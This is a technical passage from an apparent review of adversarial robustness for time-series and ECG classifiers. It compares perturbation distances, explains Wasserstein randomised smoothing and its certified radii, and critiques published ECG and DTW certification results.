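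Mean and variance alone make a very weak limit because, like the Wasserstein distance over amplitudes, they don't depend on the order of the values. The moved peak changes neither. The UCR heartbeats all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so even replacing a normal beat with a recorded infarction would leave both unchanged.

These two features are more useful when combined with another distance. Requiring a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 would exclude the impossible inputs that Fink and colleagues found in the L∞ ball around a rescaled signal. It would also rule out a constant offset, which smoothness penalties do not penalize.

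Features that depend on order could capture more of what a doctor looks for. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* suggests that people resist small perturbations because they rely on coarse features, such as the interval between main spikes and the shape of the small wave before each spike. A cardiologist could easily interpret a limit on changes to these features. However, someone would have to choose the features and set a tolerance for each, and an attacker could exploit any feature left out.

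TSA-STAT includes a certified bound, which either confirms that a prediction is stable or is inconclusive. The choice of features matters here too. A certificate covering every signal with roughly the same mean and variance would include all heartbeats rescaled to those values, so it could hold only if the classifier gave them all the same label.

### Comparing a signal with its class

*TSFool* measures how well an altered signal fits among others of its original class. Its Camouflage Coefficient is

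( ‖x_adv − m_i‖ / d_i ) / ( ‖x_adv − m_j‖ / d_j ),

where i is the original class and j is the class that the network wrongly predicts. The average signal of class i is m_i, and d_i is the average distance of that class's signals from m_i. If an altered heartbeat is 3 units from the average normal beat and 5 from the average infarction, and both classes have a spread of 4, the coefficient is 0.6. A value above 1 means that the altered signal is relatively closer to the wrong class, so the network's new answer may be reasonable.

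The coefficient addresses changed labels more directly than DTW does, but it has the same weaknesses as the norm in its formula. If half the beats in a class have a peak of height 2 at step 48 and the other half have it at step 49, the average beat has two neighbouring values of 1 and resembles neither group. The coefficient also doesn't depend on the original signal, so swapping one patient's normal beat for another's could score well. Wang, Du and colleagues therefore use it alongside the size of the perturbation. They report two human studies that support the coefficient. They also report that their attack was less visible than nine others across 11 datasets, using recurrent networks, which process a signal one step at a time.

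Some recent work uses none of these measures. GENADA, published in 2026 by Baronov and colleagues, trains a second network that produces perturbations without computing a new gradient for each signal. They measure how many predictions change, how far accuracy and the F1 score fall, and how long each attack takes. Their L∞ budget is 0.3 to 0.4, compared with the usual 0.1, and they judge visibility by looking at plots. They found some perturbations smoother than those of an iterated sign attack and others more conspicuous.

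Comparing norms could not have answered that question, because the single-step version of GENADA changes every value by exactly the budget, up or down, so its perturbations to series of the same length all have the same norm. Total variation would distinguish them by how often the perturbation changes sign. On GunPoint, one of the datasets, each series has 150 steps. With a budget of 0.3, each sign change adds 0.6 to the total variation, which can range from 0 to 89.4.

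### The distances side by side

A tester can impose several limits at once, but a perturbation then has to satisfy all of them. For example, a DTW budget allows the moved peak, but adding a total variation budget of 1 excludes it. Combining limits can close loopholes such as unrestricted offsets, but it can't allow a change that one of the limits forbids.

The table shows the value of each measure for the four test perturbations, applied to a flat signal of 96 steps with a peak of 2 at step 48. The offset represents slow drift. The units differ between rows, so values can only be compared within a row. The table also shows roughly how the number of operations grows with signal length n.

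| Measure | Shift (moved peak) | Drift (offset) | Rapid alternation | Lone spike | Computing cost | True metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.1 | n | Yes |
| L2 | 2.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.1 | n | Yes |
| L∞ | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | n | Yes |
| Wasserstein over time | 2.0 | 465.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 | n | Yes |
| Wasserstein over amplitudes | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | n log n | No: zero for reordered values |
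| DTW | 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.1 | n² | No: zero for some shifts, and breaks the triangle inequality |
| Total variation of δ | 8.0 | 0 | 19.0 | 0.2 | n | No: zero for any offset |
| Variance of neighbouring differences | 0.25 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.0002 | n | No: zero for any offset or straight-line tilt |
| Change in mean; change in variance | 0; 0 | 0.1; 0 | 0; 0.006 | 0.001; 0.004 | n | No: zero for reordered values |

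## How does Wasserstein smoothing produce a guarantee?

When an attack fails, a successful perturbation may still exist within the budget. Wasserstein smoothing, which Levine and Feizi developed for images in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, rules out such a perturbation within a radius it calculates for each input. The method makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and takes a vote. Because it applies the noise to flows of mass between neighbouring positions, the guarantee holds in Wasserstein distance.

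### Empirical and certified defences

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks researchers have tried on it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes adversarial training as the most successful. Stronger attacks later broke many empirical defences.

For each prediction, a certified defence calculates a certified radius ρ and proves that no perturbation within that distance can change the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. Most of these proofs are conservative, so they may fail to certify an input even when no small perturbation could change its prediction. A small certified radius can therefore result from a weak proof even if the classifier is robust.

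A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. A classifier that labels every heartbeat "normal" never changes its answer, so its certified radius is unlimited. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an input that has already been attacked can also receive a certificate, which then applies to the wrong label. For this reason, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. Measuring it requires the true labels, which a hospital doesn't have for a new recording.

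### Why a vote among noisy copies changes slowly

Randomised smoothing works with almost any base classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, labels each copy with the base classifier, and returns the most common label. The smoothed score f is the share that the top label would have among an unlimited number of copies.

A tiny change to the input can flip the base classifier's answer, but the vote is steadier because two similar signals produce almost the same collection of noisy copies. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) made this idea precise in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy adds noise to calculations on a database so that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. They treated the input's values as the records, so that a small change to the input barely changes the probability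 of any label.

The guarantee for the L1 norm uses Laplace noise, whose probability density is proportional to exp(−|z|/b), where z is the noise and b sets its scale. Suppose an attacker changes one value from x to x′. For any noisy value v, the distances |v − x| and |v − x′| differ by at most |x − x′|, so the probability density at v changes by a factor of at most exp(|x − x′|/b). When every value has its own independent noise, the factors multiply and their exponents add. The limit for the whole signal is therefore exp(‖x − x′‖₁/b), where x and x′ now stand for the original and altered signals.

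Each label's share of the vote is the total probability of the noisy copies that receive it, so no label's share can change by more than this factor, whatever the base classifier. The exponent contains the L1 norm because the logarithm of the Laplace density falls in proportion to absolute distance. Gaussian noise gives an L2 guarantee instead, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest L2 radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone.

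### From signals to flows

To carry the L1 guarantee over to Wasserstein distance, Levine and Feizi describe each signal by flows instead of values. Let φ_i be the mass that moves from step i to step i + 1, with a negative number for movement to the left. Applying these flows to a signal x gives

x′_i = x_i + φ_(i−1) − φ_i,

where φ_0 and φ_n are zero because nothing crosses the ends of the signal.

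Only one set of flows turns x into a given x′. The first step can exchange mass only with the second, so φ_1 must equal x_1 − x′_1. Once φ_1 is known, the equation for the second step fixes φ_2, and so on along the signal. The result is

φ_i = (x_1 + ... + x_i) − (x′_1 + ... + x′_i).

The flow from each time step to the next is the running total of the difference between the two signals up to that step. The absolute values of these flows add up to the Wasserstein distance along the time axis, by the closed form for one dimension.

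Levine and Feizi then choose a fixed reference signal and describe every other signal by the flows that turn the reference into it. These flows are the signal's coordinates. With the reference (5, 0, 0, 0, 0), the toy heartbeat (0, 1, 3, 1, 0) has the coordinates (5, 4, 1, 0), and the same heartbeat delayed by one step has (5, 5, 4, 1). The coordinates differ by 0, 1, 3 and 1, so their L1 distance is 5, which is also the Wasserstein distance between the two signals. Adding Laplace noise to the coordinates gives a guarantee in L1 distance, which in one dimension is exactly a guarantee in Wasserstein distance between the signals.

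Only the proof uses the reference signal. Because flows can be added, a program can draw random flows and apply them directly to the input. The base classifier then labels an ordinary signal without using the coordinates.

Flows can't create or destroy mass, so the guarantee covers only altered signals with the same total as the original. It doesn't cover even a small constant offset. Levine and Feizi's theorem also assumes that the original and altered inputs have no negative values and each sum to 1.

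### Images have more than one set of flows

An image has vertical flows as well as horizontal ones. A 28 × 28 image of a digit has 784 pixels but 1,512 flows between neighbouring pixels, so many different sets of flows can turn one image into another. For example, sending 0.1 units of mass clockwise around a square of four pixels leaves the image unchanged, because each pixel loses as much as it gains. These flows have an L1 norm of 0.4, although the Wasserstein distance between an image and itself is zero. In two dimensions, the L1 norm of a set of flows is therefore an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, which equals the smallest L1 norm of any set of flows that turns one image into the other.

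The guarantee still holds because the vote depends on the image, not on which coordinates describe it. From any coordinates for the original image, the smallest flows that produce the altered image lead to one valid set of coordinates for it, at an L1 distance equal to the Wasserstein distance. The L1 guarantee covers the vote at that point, which is the vote for the altered image.

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) shows that the L1 ball around an image's coordinates in this argument also contains flows that would make some pixels negative. A proof that covers these impossible images may certify a smaller radius than it could without them. In an example with a linear classifier, excluding them made the certified radius about 1.6 times as large.

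### A looser conversion for DTW

A similar conversion can produce a guarantee in DTW distance. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) apply Gaussian noise to time-series anomaly detectors, which gives an L2 radius. They then use a quick lower bound on DTW to find a threshold such that every signal outside the L2 ball is at least that far away in DTW distance. Any signal closer than the threshold must therefore lie inside the ball, where the L2 guarantee applies. Under DTW-based attacks, their detectors' F1 scores were up to 18.7% higher than those of models with an ordinary norm certificate.

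This conversion can require a very large L2 radius, because DTW assigns zero distance to some changes that are large in L2. For the flat test signal with a single peak of height 2, if DTW can match points at most one step apart, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a DTW radius of zero until the L2 radius exceeds √12 ≈ 3.46. Deleting the peak is an L2 change of only 2, so a positive DTW radius for this signal would also prove that the detector gives the same answer when the signal's only feature is missing. The flow conversion doesn't require a larger radius in one dimension, because the L1 distance between the flows equals the Wasserstein distance.

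### The certificate and its radius

Let σ be the standard deviation of the Laplace noise on each flow, so that b = σ/√2. If an attacker changes the signal by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ, each label's share of the vote changes by a factor of at most exp(√2·ρ/σ). In the worst case, the top label's share falls from f to f·exp(−√2·ρ/σ), and the combined share of all other labels rises from 1 − f to (1 − f)·exp(√2·ρ/σ). The top label can't lose if

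f ≥ exp(2√2·ρ/σ)·(1 − f).

Wang and colleagues later applied the same condition to ECGs. Taking logarithms and solving for the largest ρ gives the certified radius:

ρ = σ/(2√2) · ln( f/(1 − f) ).

With σ = 0.01 and f = 0.99, the logarithm is ln 99 ≈ 4.60 and the radius is about 0.016. On a signal whose values sum to 1, the guarantee covers moving 1.6% of the mass by one step, or 0.16% by ten steps.

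At that radius, the factor is about 9.95. The top label's share could fall from 0.99 to 0.0995, and the others' share could rise from 0.01 to 0.0995, which is a tie. But these shares add up to only about 0.2, and all the shares must add up to 1, so the two worst cases can't happen at once. The radius is therefore smaller than it needs to be, and *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a tighter bound for the same noise.

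More noise increases the radius only if the vote remains decisive. Doubling σ from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the radius if f stays at 0.99, but f usually falls because the base classifier is classifying noisier signals. If f drops below about 0.91, the radius is smaller than it was at σ = 0.01. At f = 0.5, the radius is zero at any noise level.

The formula also requires σ to be a standard deviation, but many programming libraries take the scale b instead. Entering σ as b produces noise with a standard deviation √2 times as large as intended. The guarantee remains valid, but the formula understates the radius by a factor of √2.

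### Estimating the score from a sample

Nobody can calculate f exactly for a large neural network, so a program must estimate it from a limited number of noisy copies. Using the raw average would be unsafe because it can be too high. If the true score is 0.9, there is a 12% chance that 20 noisy copies all receive the top label. The raw average would then be 1, and the formula would give an infinite radius.

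The program needs a lower bound that is unlikely to exceed the true score. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, describes the usual choice, the Clopper–Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, its lower bound is the score at which the top label would have a 5% chance of getting at least as many votes as it did. When all 20 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86. With σ = 0.01, the radius is then about 0.006 instead of infinite.

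Levine and Feizi adapt a two-stage procedure from Cohen and colleagues. They first classify 1,000 noisy copies to find the label with the most votes. They then classify 10,000 new copies and calculate a lower bound on that label's score at 95% confidence. They use new copies because the label may have won the first vote partly by luck, so reusing those votes could overstate its score. If 9,900 of the 10,000 copies receive the top label, the lower bound is about 0.988, which reduces the radius from 0.0162 to about 0.0157.

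The procedure assigns the rest of the vote, 1 − f, to the other labels together, so it needs only one statistical bound. This does not weaken the guarantee when there are two labels, but when there are five, a label with 45% of the vote may be far ahead of the others and still get no certificate, because its share is below one half.

For any given input, the chance of a false certificate is at most 5%. Cohen and colleagues used a stricter limit of 0.1% and 100,000 copies, which Voráček describes as standard practice.

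The sample size also limits the radius, even for a classifier that never changes its answer. If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9997, so the radius can't exceed about 2.9σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit by only 0.8σ. Voráček proposes drawing copies until there is enough evidence to decide whether an input is robust at a chosen radius. This uses fewer copies for easy cases and more for close ones, while keeping the overall risk of a false certificate fixed.

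### The image results

In 2019, Levine and Feizi knew of no earlier certified defence against Wasserstein attacks. They tested theirs on MNIST images of handwritten digits and compared it with a simpler method that adds Laplace noise directly to the pixels. They converted the simpler method's L1 guarantee into a Wasserstein guarantee, using the fact that the L1 distance is at most twice the Wasserstein distance.

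The median certified radius in the table is the largest radius at which the classifier was correct and certified on at least half of the images. Base accuracy is the base classifier's accuracy on single noisy images.

| σ | Flow noise: smoothed accuracy | Flow noise: base accuracy | Flow noise: median radius | Pixel noise: smoothed accuracy | Pixel noise: base accuracy | Pixel noise: median radius |
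|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 97.9% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 95.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 89.3% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 79.7% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 67.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 43.7% | 0 | 61.4% | 33.8% | 0 |

The best median radius, 0.0132, corresponds to moving about 1.3% of an image's mass by one pixel. On CIFAR-10's colour photographs, the best median radius was only 0.000223, or about 0.02% of the mass, with a smoothed accuracy of 77.6%.

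These radii use a slightly different formula because the attack they were meant to resist measures straight-line distance between pixels. Levine and Feizi's flows run only along rows and columns, which makes a diagonal move up to √2 times as long. Levine and Feizi therefore divided their radii by √2, which gives ρ = (σ/4)·ln(f/(1 − f)). A one-dimensional signal has no diagonals, so it doesn't need this correction.

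The number of noisy copies limited some of the results. With 10,000 copies, the image formula can't give a radius above 2.03σ, which is 0.0101 at σ = 0.005. The reported median for the digits equals this maximum, so every noisy copy of at least half of the digits must have received the correct label. The same is true of CIFAR-10 at the lowest noise level, where the median was 0.000101. With 100,000 copies, the digit median could have risen to at most 0.0130, close to the best median in the table.

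Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed digit classifier with the method of Wong and colleagues. The attack succeeded at a median radius about 100 times the median certified radius. Some of this gap may come from the attack, since Wu and colleagues later showed that its inexact projection misses many successful perturbations. The rest would come from the proof being conservative. Adversarial training withstood large perturbations better than smoothing did but provided no certificate.

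Flows can also provide a guarantee without smoothing. Converting flows to pixel values is a linear operation, so Wegel and colleagues built it into a network's first layer and applied an existing method for proving L1 robustness. For a three-layer network that classifies digits, they certified radii about four times as large as those of a smoothed classifier with similar base accuracy. They warn that their method scales poorly to deeper networks, while the smoothing guarantee doesn't depend on depth.

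### What the noise does to a signal

Let z_i be the random flow from step i to step i + 1. Each step gains the flow from its left and loses the flow to its right, so the value at step i changes by z_(i−1) − z_i. For example, flows of 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 turn the toy heartbeat into (−0.1, 1.3, 2.7, 0.9, 0.2). The total is still 5, although one value is now negative.

Neighbouring steps share a flow, which one step gains and the other loses. This gives their changes a correlation of −0.5, so a rise at one step tends to accompany a fall at the next. The noise is therefore mostly high-frequency. About 82% of its power lies in the upper half of the frequency range, compared with 50% for independent noise, and none of it is in a constant shift. At 125 measurements per second, the noise has over 1,000 times as much power at 50 Hz as at 1 Hz.

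Flows within a stretch of the signal cancel, so only the flows across its two ends change its total. The variance of that total is 2σ² regardless of the stretch's length, whereas independent noise of standard deviation σ on each value would give a variance of kσ² over k steps. Over the 20 steps after the main spike of a heartbeat, flow noise disturbs the average level less than a third as much as independent noise does.

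Levine and Feizi use the same reasoning to explain their image results. In a square patch of k × k pixels, only flows across the edge change the total brightness, so its variance is 4kσ², compared with k²σ² when noise is added to each pixel independently. They suggest that this is why the base classifier was more accurate on images with flow noise (95.0%) than on images with pixel noise (89.3%) at σ = 0.01.

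The advantage of flow noise depends on the width of the feature the classifier uses. For a single value away from the ends of the signal, flow noise has twice the variance of independent noise with the same σ. When values are summed over a stretch of the signal, the two variances are equal at two steps, and flow noise has the lower variance only over longer stretches. Flow noise therefore preserves the level of a broad wave better than independent noise does, but disturbs the height of a one-step spike more.

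## Why does smoothing protect ECG classifiers so little?

Wang and colleagues adapted Wasserstein smoothing to heartbeats and found that it restored the correct label for few of the signals that WPGD had altered. The number of noisy copies, the training of the network and the distance that the attack used are more plausible explanations than the method's origin in images. The guarantee is tighter for a one-dimensional signal than for an image, so that origin is an unlikely reason for the poor result, though it leads Wang and colleagues to suggest that time series need a method of their own.

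### The two tests

In the first test, Wang and colleagues measured certified accuracy on unaltered test heartbeats. They set the noise level σ to 0.01 and averaged the network's scores over 100 noisy copies of each heartbeat. Certified accuracy reached 100% for radii below 0.01, fell as the radius grew, and levelled off beyond 0.1.

The second test used σ = 0.1, again with 100 copies, on heartbeats from ECG200 and ECG5000 that WPGD had already attacked successfully, so accuracy without smoothing was zero. Smoothing restored some accuracy when the Wasserstein distance was small. The gain shrank as the distance grew and stayed flat beyond about 0.06, which Wang and colleagues call the greatest certified radius. When the attack's L∞ limit was 0.2 instead of 0.1, the gain was very small at every distance.

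Even these gains may overstate the protection, because the attack targeted the network without smoothing. An attacker who knew about the smoothing would attack the smoothed classifier. The image experiments in *Wasserstein Smoothing* did this by averaging scores over 128 noisy copies to estimate each gradient, then classifying 10,000 copies at every step to check whether the attack had worked. The gains also call for caution because ECG200 has only two labels, so guessing at random would restore half of the lost accuracy.

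### What 100 noisy copies can certify

The certified figures are hard to reconcile with the number of copies. Even if all 100 copies agree, the 95% lower bound on f, the top label's share of the vote, is only 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.970. The radius formula then gives

ρ = 0.01/(2√2) · ln(0.970/0.030) ≈ 0.012.

This formula cannot give any heartbeat a larger radius with 100 copies. The limit rises to about 0.029 with 10,000 copies, the number used in *Wasserstein Smoothing*.

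Wang and colleagues averaged the network's probabilities (soft scores) instead of counting votes. This doesn't raise the limit, because a copy with a probability of exactly 1 is no stronger evidence than a vote. Hoeffding's inequality, a common bound for such averages, gives a smaller limit of 0.007.

The reported radii are much larger. Certifying a radius of 0.06 at σ = 0.01 requires a 1 − f of about 4 · 10⁻⁸, and a program would need about 70 million copies, all in agreement, to establish this at 95% confidence. A radius of 0.1 requires a 1 − f of about 5 · 10⁻¹³, which would take almost six trillion copies.

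The most likely explanation is that the program used the raw average in the certification condition, without a confidence bound. A confident network can give a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. Then 1 − f is zero, and the condition holds for every radius. As the radius grew, certified accuracy would stop falling once the only heartbeats still certified were those with f = 1.

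Rounding could also explain the figure of 0.06. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴. At σ = 0.01, a score of 1 − 2⁻²⁴ gives a radius of 0.059, so any heartbeat would have either a radius of at most 0.059 or an unlimited one.

Two details could weaken this inference from the printed settings. First, Wang and colleagues don't state the level at which certified accuracy stopped falling. If that level was zero, the plateau needs no explanation, though certificates much beyond 0.012 would still lack support. Second, the figure of 0.06 could belong to the second test, where σ was 0.1. A score of about 0.85 would then be enough, and 100 copies can establish that.

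Wang and colleagues may have calculated the certified accuracy of 100% using only heartbeats that the network already classified correctly. By the paper's definition, certified accuracy can't exceed the smoothed classifier's accuracy on the whole test set. The best unsmoothed network scored 91.6% on ECG200 and 99.3% on ECGFiveDays. Smoothing can correct a few errors, but it is unlikely to correct all of them with so little noise.

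### Too little noise, or the wrong training

Flow noise with σ = 0.01 changes a typical value by about 0.014, or 1.4% of a heartbeat's standard deviation, so the 100 copies are almost identical. The classifier can easily give them all the same label, so this agreement certifies only a small radius.

The same σ would overwhelm signals that sum to 1, as the smoothing theorem assumes. Over 96 steps, the average value of such a signal is about 0.0104, which is less than the noise. The archive's heartbeats have a mean of zero, so they can't be divided by their total to make them sum to 1. But the one-dimensional proof doesn't require positive values or a total of 1. If the distance is the sum of the absolute running totals of the difference between the original and altered signals, the proof requires only that the two signals have equal totals.

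At σ = 0.1, a typical value changes by 0.14, and training with noise begins to matter. *Wasserstein Smoothing* trained its base classifiers on images with the same kind of noise used in the vote, drawn once per image in each pass through the training data. Wang and colleagues don't mention any such training. If they smoothed the original networks, those networks had to classify heartbeats with a fast jitter that was absent from their training data. The votes would then be less decisive, and some would go to the wrong label even without an attack.

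A simple way to separate these explanations would be to train one network on clean heartbeats and another on noisy ones, then compare their accuracy under smoothing on unaltered heartbeats at several noise levels. If the first network does badly at σ = 0.1 and the second does well, the problem is the training.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only altered heartbeats whose values have the same sum as the original's, but WPGD, as described, doesn't keep that sum fixed. A perturbation that adds even 0.001 to the sum falls outside the theorem, although a smoothed classifier might still resist it in practice.

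The program could close this gap by also adding random noise to a flow out of the last step. There would then be n flows for n values, and every perturbation would correspond to exactly one set of flows. The absolute flows would add up to the full Wasserstein distance over time, including the final running total, and the usual L1 proof would apply unchanged. Wang and colleagues say the dimension of their noise corresponds to the input's, so their program may already include this flow.

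The repair helps more with some perturbations than with others. Raising only the last of 96 values by 0.1 produces a distance of 0.1, which a realistic radius could cover, but raising all 96 by 0.1 produces a distance of 465.6, which is too large for a realistic radius to cover.

A mismatch between distances could matter even more. Several numbers that Wang and colleagues report don't fit the distance over time, and the second smoothing test adds two more signs of this.

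For an attack at a distance of 0.06, measured with the distance that the method certifies, the absolute changes add up to at most 0.12 over the whole heartbeat, while the smoothing noise at σ = 0.1 adds up to about 10 over 96 steps. The certification condition guarantees that any heartbeat whose correct label had a score of at least 0.85 before the attack keeps that label afterwards, provided the attack preserves the total. If the gain at 0.06 was small, either few of the attacked heartbeats had such a score or the attacks lay outside the guarantee.

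The scores could be low if WPGD succeeded mainly on heartbeats that were already close to a decision boundary. A network trained without noise would lower them further.

The effect of the L∞ limit is harder to explain this way. No single value can change by more than the distance over time, so at distances below 0.1, limits of 0.1 and 0.2 allow the same perturbations. Yet Wang and colleagues report much smaller gains with the looser limit. The clipping step could still affect where the search starts, and so which perturbation it finds. But one would expect this difference if the program had bounded some other quantity, such as the Wasserstein distance over amplitudes.

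In that case the attacks could fall far outside the certified radius. A perturbation that alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 over 96 steps has a distance over time of 9.6. At σ = 0.1, the largest radius that 100 copies can certify is 0.12, about an eightieth of that distance. A tester could check this by computing each adversarial example's distance over time from the original heartbeat and counting how many fall within the certified radius.

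### A limit that more copies don't remove

Even if all of these problems were fixed, the radius would still be small compared with the changes that motivated the Wasserstein distance. Moving a peak of height 2 by one step has a distance of 2. When all 10,000 copies agree, the certified radius is about 2.9σ, so covering this shift requires σ ≈ 0.70. The noise would then change each value by about 1.0, which is the standard deviation of the heartbeat.

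A network could still estimate the level of a broad wave through this noise, but the sharp main spike would be hard to locate, and a classifier that depends on that spike would lose accuracy. A useful certificate for shifts needs either a network that works under heavy noise or a proof that gives a stronger guarantee from the same vote.

In one dimension, only one set of flows between neighbours turns one signal into another with the same total. Designing a transport plan that suits time series better, as Wang and colleagues propose, would therefore mean using a different distance. The noise and the proof leave more room for improvement.

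### Getting more from the same vote

The condition that Wang and colleagues used combines two worst cases that can't happen at once. It is enough to require that the other labels together stay at or below half of the vote. An attack at distance ρ can multiply their share, 1 − f, by at most exp(√2·ρ/σ), so the top label is safe as long as

(1 − f)·exp(√2·ρ/σ) ≤ 1/2, which gives ρ = (σ/√2)·ln( 1/(2(1 − f)) ).

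This requires changing only the last line of the program. For 100 copies in agreement at σ = 0.01, the radius rises from 0.012 to 0.020, and for 10,000 copies, from 0.029 to 0.052. The noise needed to cover the one-step shift falls from σ ≈ 0.70 to 0.38.

Smoothing can also use uniform noise between −λ and λ instead of Laplace noise. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) restates an earlier theorem that, with this noise, no label's share of the vote can differ by more than d/(2λ) between two inputs at L1 distance d. If only the top label's share f is known, the certified radius is λ(2f − 1).

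The table compares the three radii for noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.017.

| Share of the vote, f | Laplace noise, original condition | Laplace noise, improved condition | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0049 | 0.0065 | 0.0104 |
| 0.90 | 0.0078 | 0.0114 | 0.0139 |
| 0.99 | 0.0162 | 0.0277 | 0.0170 |

Uniform noise is better when the vote is divided, and Laplace noise is better when it is nearly unanimous. The radius for uniform noise never exceeds λ, however strong the agreement. The comparison assumes both kinds of noise produce the same f, which a tester would have to check on real heartbeats.

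### Removing the sampling error

Levine and Feizi go further and remove the random sampling. Their splitting noise places random cuts along the range of possible values and, rather than adding anything to a value, replaces it with the midpoint of the interval that contains it.

Suppose a value lies between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.5, so the method cuts that range once, at a random point. The values 0.40 and 0.43 get different midpoints only if the cut falls between them, which has a probability of 0.03. For a whole signal, the probability that any midpoint differs is at most the sum of these probabilities, which equals the L1 distance divided by 2λ. The guarantee is therefore the same as for uniform noise.

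That sum is a valid upper limit even if the cuts for different values depend on one another, so a single random number can shift all the cuts together. If the data take only a limited set of values, the cuts have a limited number of distinct positions. For an ordinary digital image with 256 brightness levels and λ = 0.5, there are 255. A program can classify the input once for each position and compute every label's share exactly.

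Exact vote shares have two advantages for ECGs. They need no confidence bound, so there is no need to choose between 100 and 10,000 copies. The radius is also λ times the difference between the shares of the top two labels, so a heartbeat from ECG5000 could be certified with less than half of the vote if no other label came close.

On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's method certified 36% of images correctly at an L1 radius of 4, compared with 27% for uniform noise. The advantage was small at short distances, with 72% against 71% at a radius of 0.5. At the highest noise level, their method certified an image in 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44.

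They didn't test time series or Wasserstein distance, but the method should work on one-dimensional signals. The program would cut the running totals of the signal instead of its values, then rebuild a signal from the midpoints. An ECG recorder stores values in fixed steps, so the running totals also move in fixed steps. If the recorder's step is 0.005 and λ = 0.5, the exact vote needs 200 classifications. The program would have to work on the raw recording and treat the usual rescaling as part of the classifier, because rescaling gives each heartbeat a different step size.

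### Ensembles within one network

A more decisive vote also gives a larger radius. In *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary randomised smoothing performed only modestly on time series, and tried to make the base classifier less erratic under noise. The standard remedy is to train several networks and average their outputs, but this multiplies the training time.

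Their self-ensemble trains one network on noisy signals in which a random mask sets about 10% of the values to zero. To certify a signal, the program applies five fixed masks to each noisy copy, averages the network's five outputs and counts the result as one vote. Averaging reduces the variation between votes, so more of them tend to go to the top label. Training takes about a fifth as long as training five separate networks.

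The benefit depended on the data. For one convolutional network on ChlorineConcentration, a set of sensor signals, the average certified L2 radius rose from 0.243 to 0.532, while accuracy fell from 59.5% to 58.5%. For the same network on SyntheticControl, a set of simulated signals, the radius fell from 0.902 to 0.808 and accuracy from 99.7% to 84.0%. Both comparisons used σ = 0.4. Dong and colleagues also found that masks worked poorly with recurrent networks, probably because these networks read a signal step by step and are sensitive to missing values.

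Average radius can be misleading. At σ = 1.6 on ChlorineConcentration, every combination of network and method had an average radius of about 3 or more, but accuracy was always between 53.7% and 55.1%. Networks that gave almost every signal the same label would produce this pattern, because predictions that rarely change under noise get large certified radii.

The masks reduced the success rate of L2 attacks on ChlorineConcentration from 0.55 to 0.24 at a budget of 0.25, but only from 0.96 to 0.84 at a budget of 1. They made little difference on CricketX, a set of motion recordings. None of the six datasets contains ECGs, and the team didn't test Wasserstein attacks. The masks could work with flow noise without a new proof, because they are fixed parts of the base classifier and the smoothing guarantee holds for any base classifier.

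Published work on certifying time series seems to include only one test against Wasserstein attacks, by Wang and colleagues. Belkhouja and Doppa's statistical certificate gives a different kind of guarantee, because it bounds changes in features such as the mean.

### A certificate in DTW distance

Liu and colleagues changed the distance instead. Their certificate is for anomaly detectors, which score a window of a signal and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Their smoothed detector adds Gaussian noise to 1,000 copies of the window and uses the median score, which a few extreme scores can't distort.

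Changing the window by a Euclidean distance of r can shift the percentiles of its scores under noise by at most a known amount. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the 20th percentile of an anomalous window's scores is above the threshold. The 20th percentile of a normal distribution lies 0.84 standard deviations below its median, so the median score stays above the threshold for any change up to r = 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42.

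The next step turns r into a DTW radius. If DTW can match values up to w steps apart, a change costs little when the new value already occurs nearby. For each step i, let Δ_i be the largest difference between x_i and any value within w steps of it. This is the slack at that step. R is the Euclidean length of all the slacks together, √(Δ_1² + ... + Δ_n²), and M is the largest single slack. Liu and colleagues give the DTW radius as

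e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and e = 0 otherwise.

With r = 1, R = 0.6 and M = 0.2, this is √0.68 − 0.2 ≈ 0.62.

This radius appears to be too large. The proof minimizes a lower bound on DTW distance over all changes of Euclidean size r. It assumes the minimum occurs when the change uses up the slack at every step and puts all the remainder into one step. Spreading the remainder over all the steps, in proportion to their slacks, gives a lower value, r − R, which is 0.4 in the example.

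The difference matters, for example, for a nine-step signal that rises by 0.2 at each step, when DTW can match values at most one step apart. Every slack is 0.2, so R = 0.6 and M = 0.2, as before. Raising every value by 0.334 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.002, just outside the guaranteed r = 1. But the raised signal is close to the original shifted one step earlier, so its DTW distance is only 0.606. The claimed radius of 0.62 therefore includes a signal that the Euclidean guarantee doesn't cover. Replacing the formula with r − R would repair the proof.

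### What the DTW experiments measure

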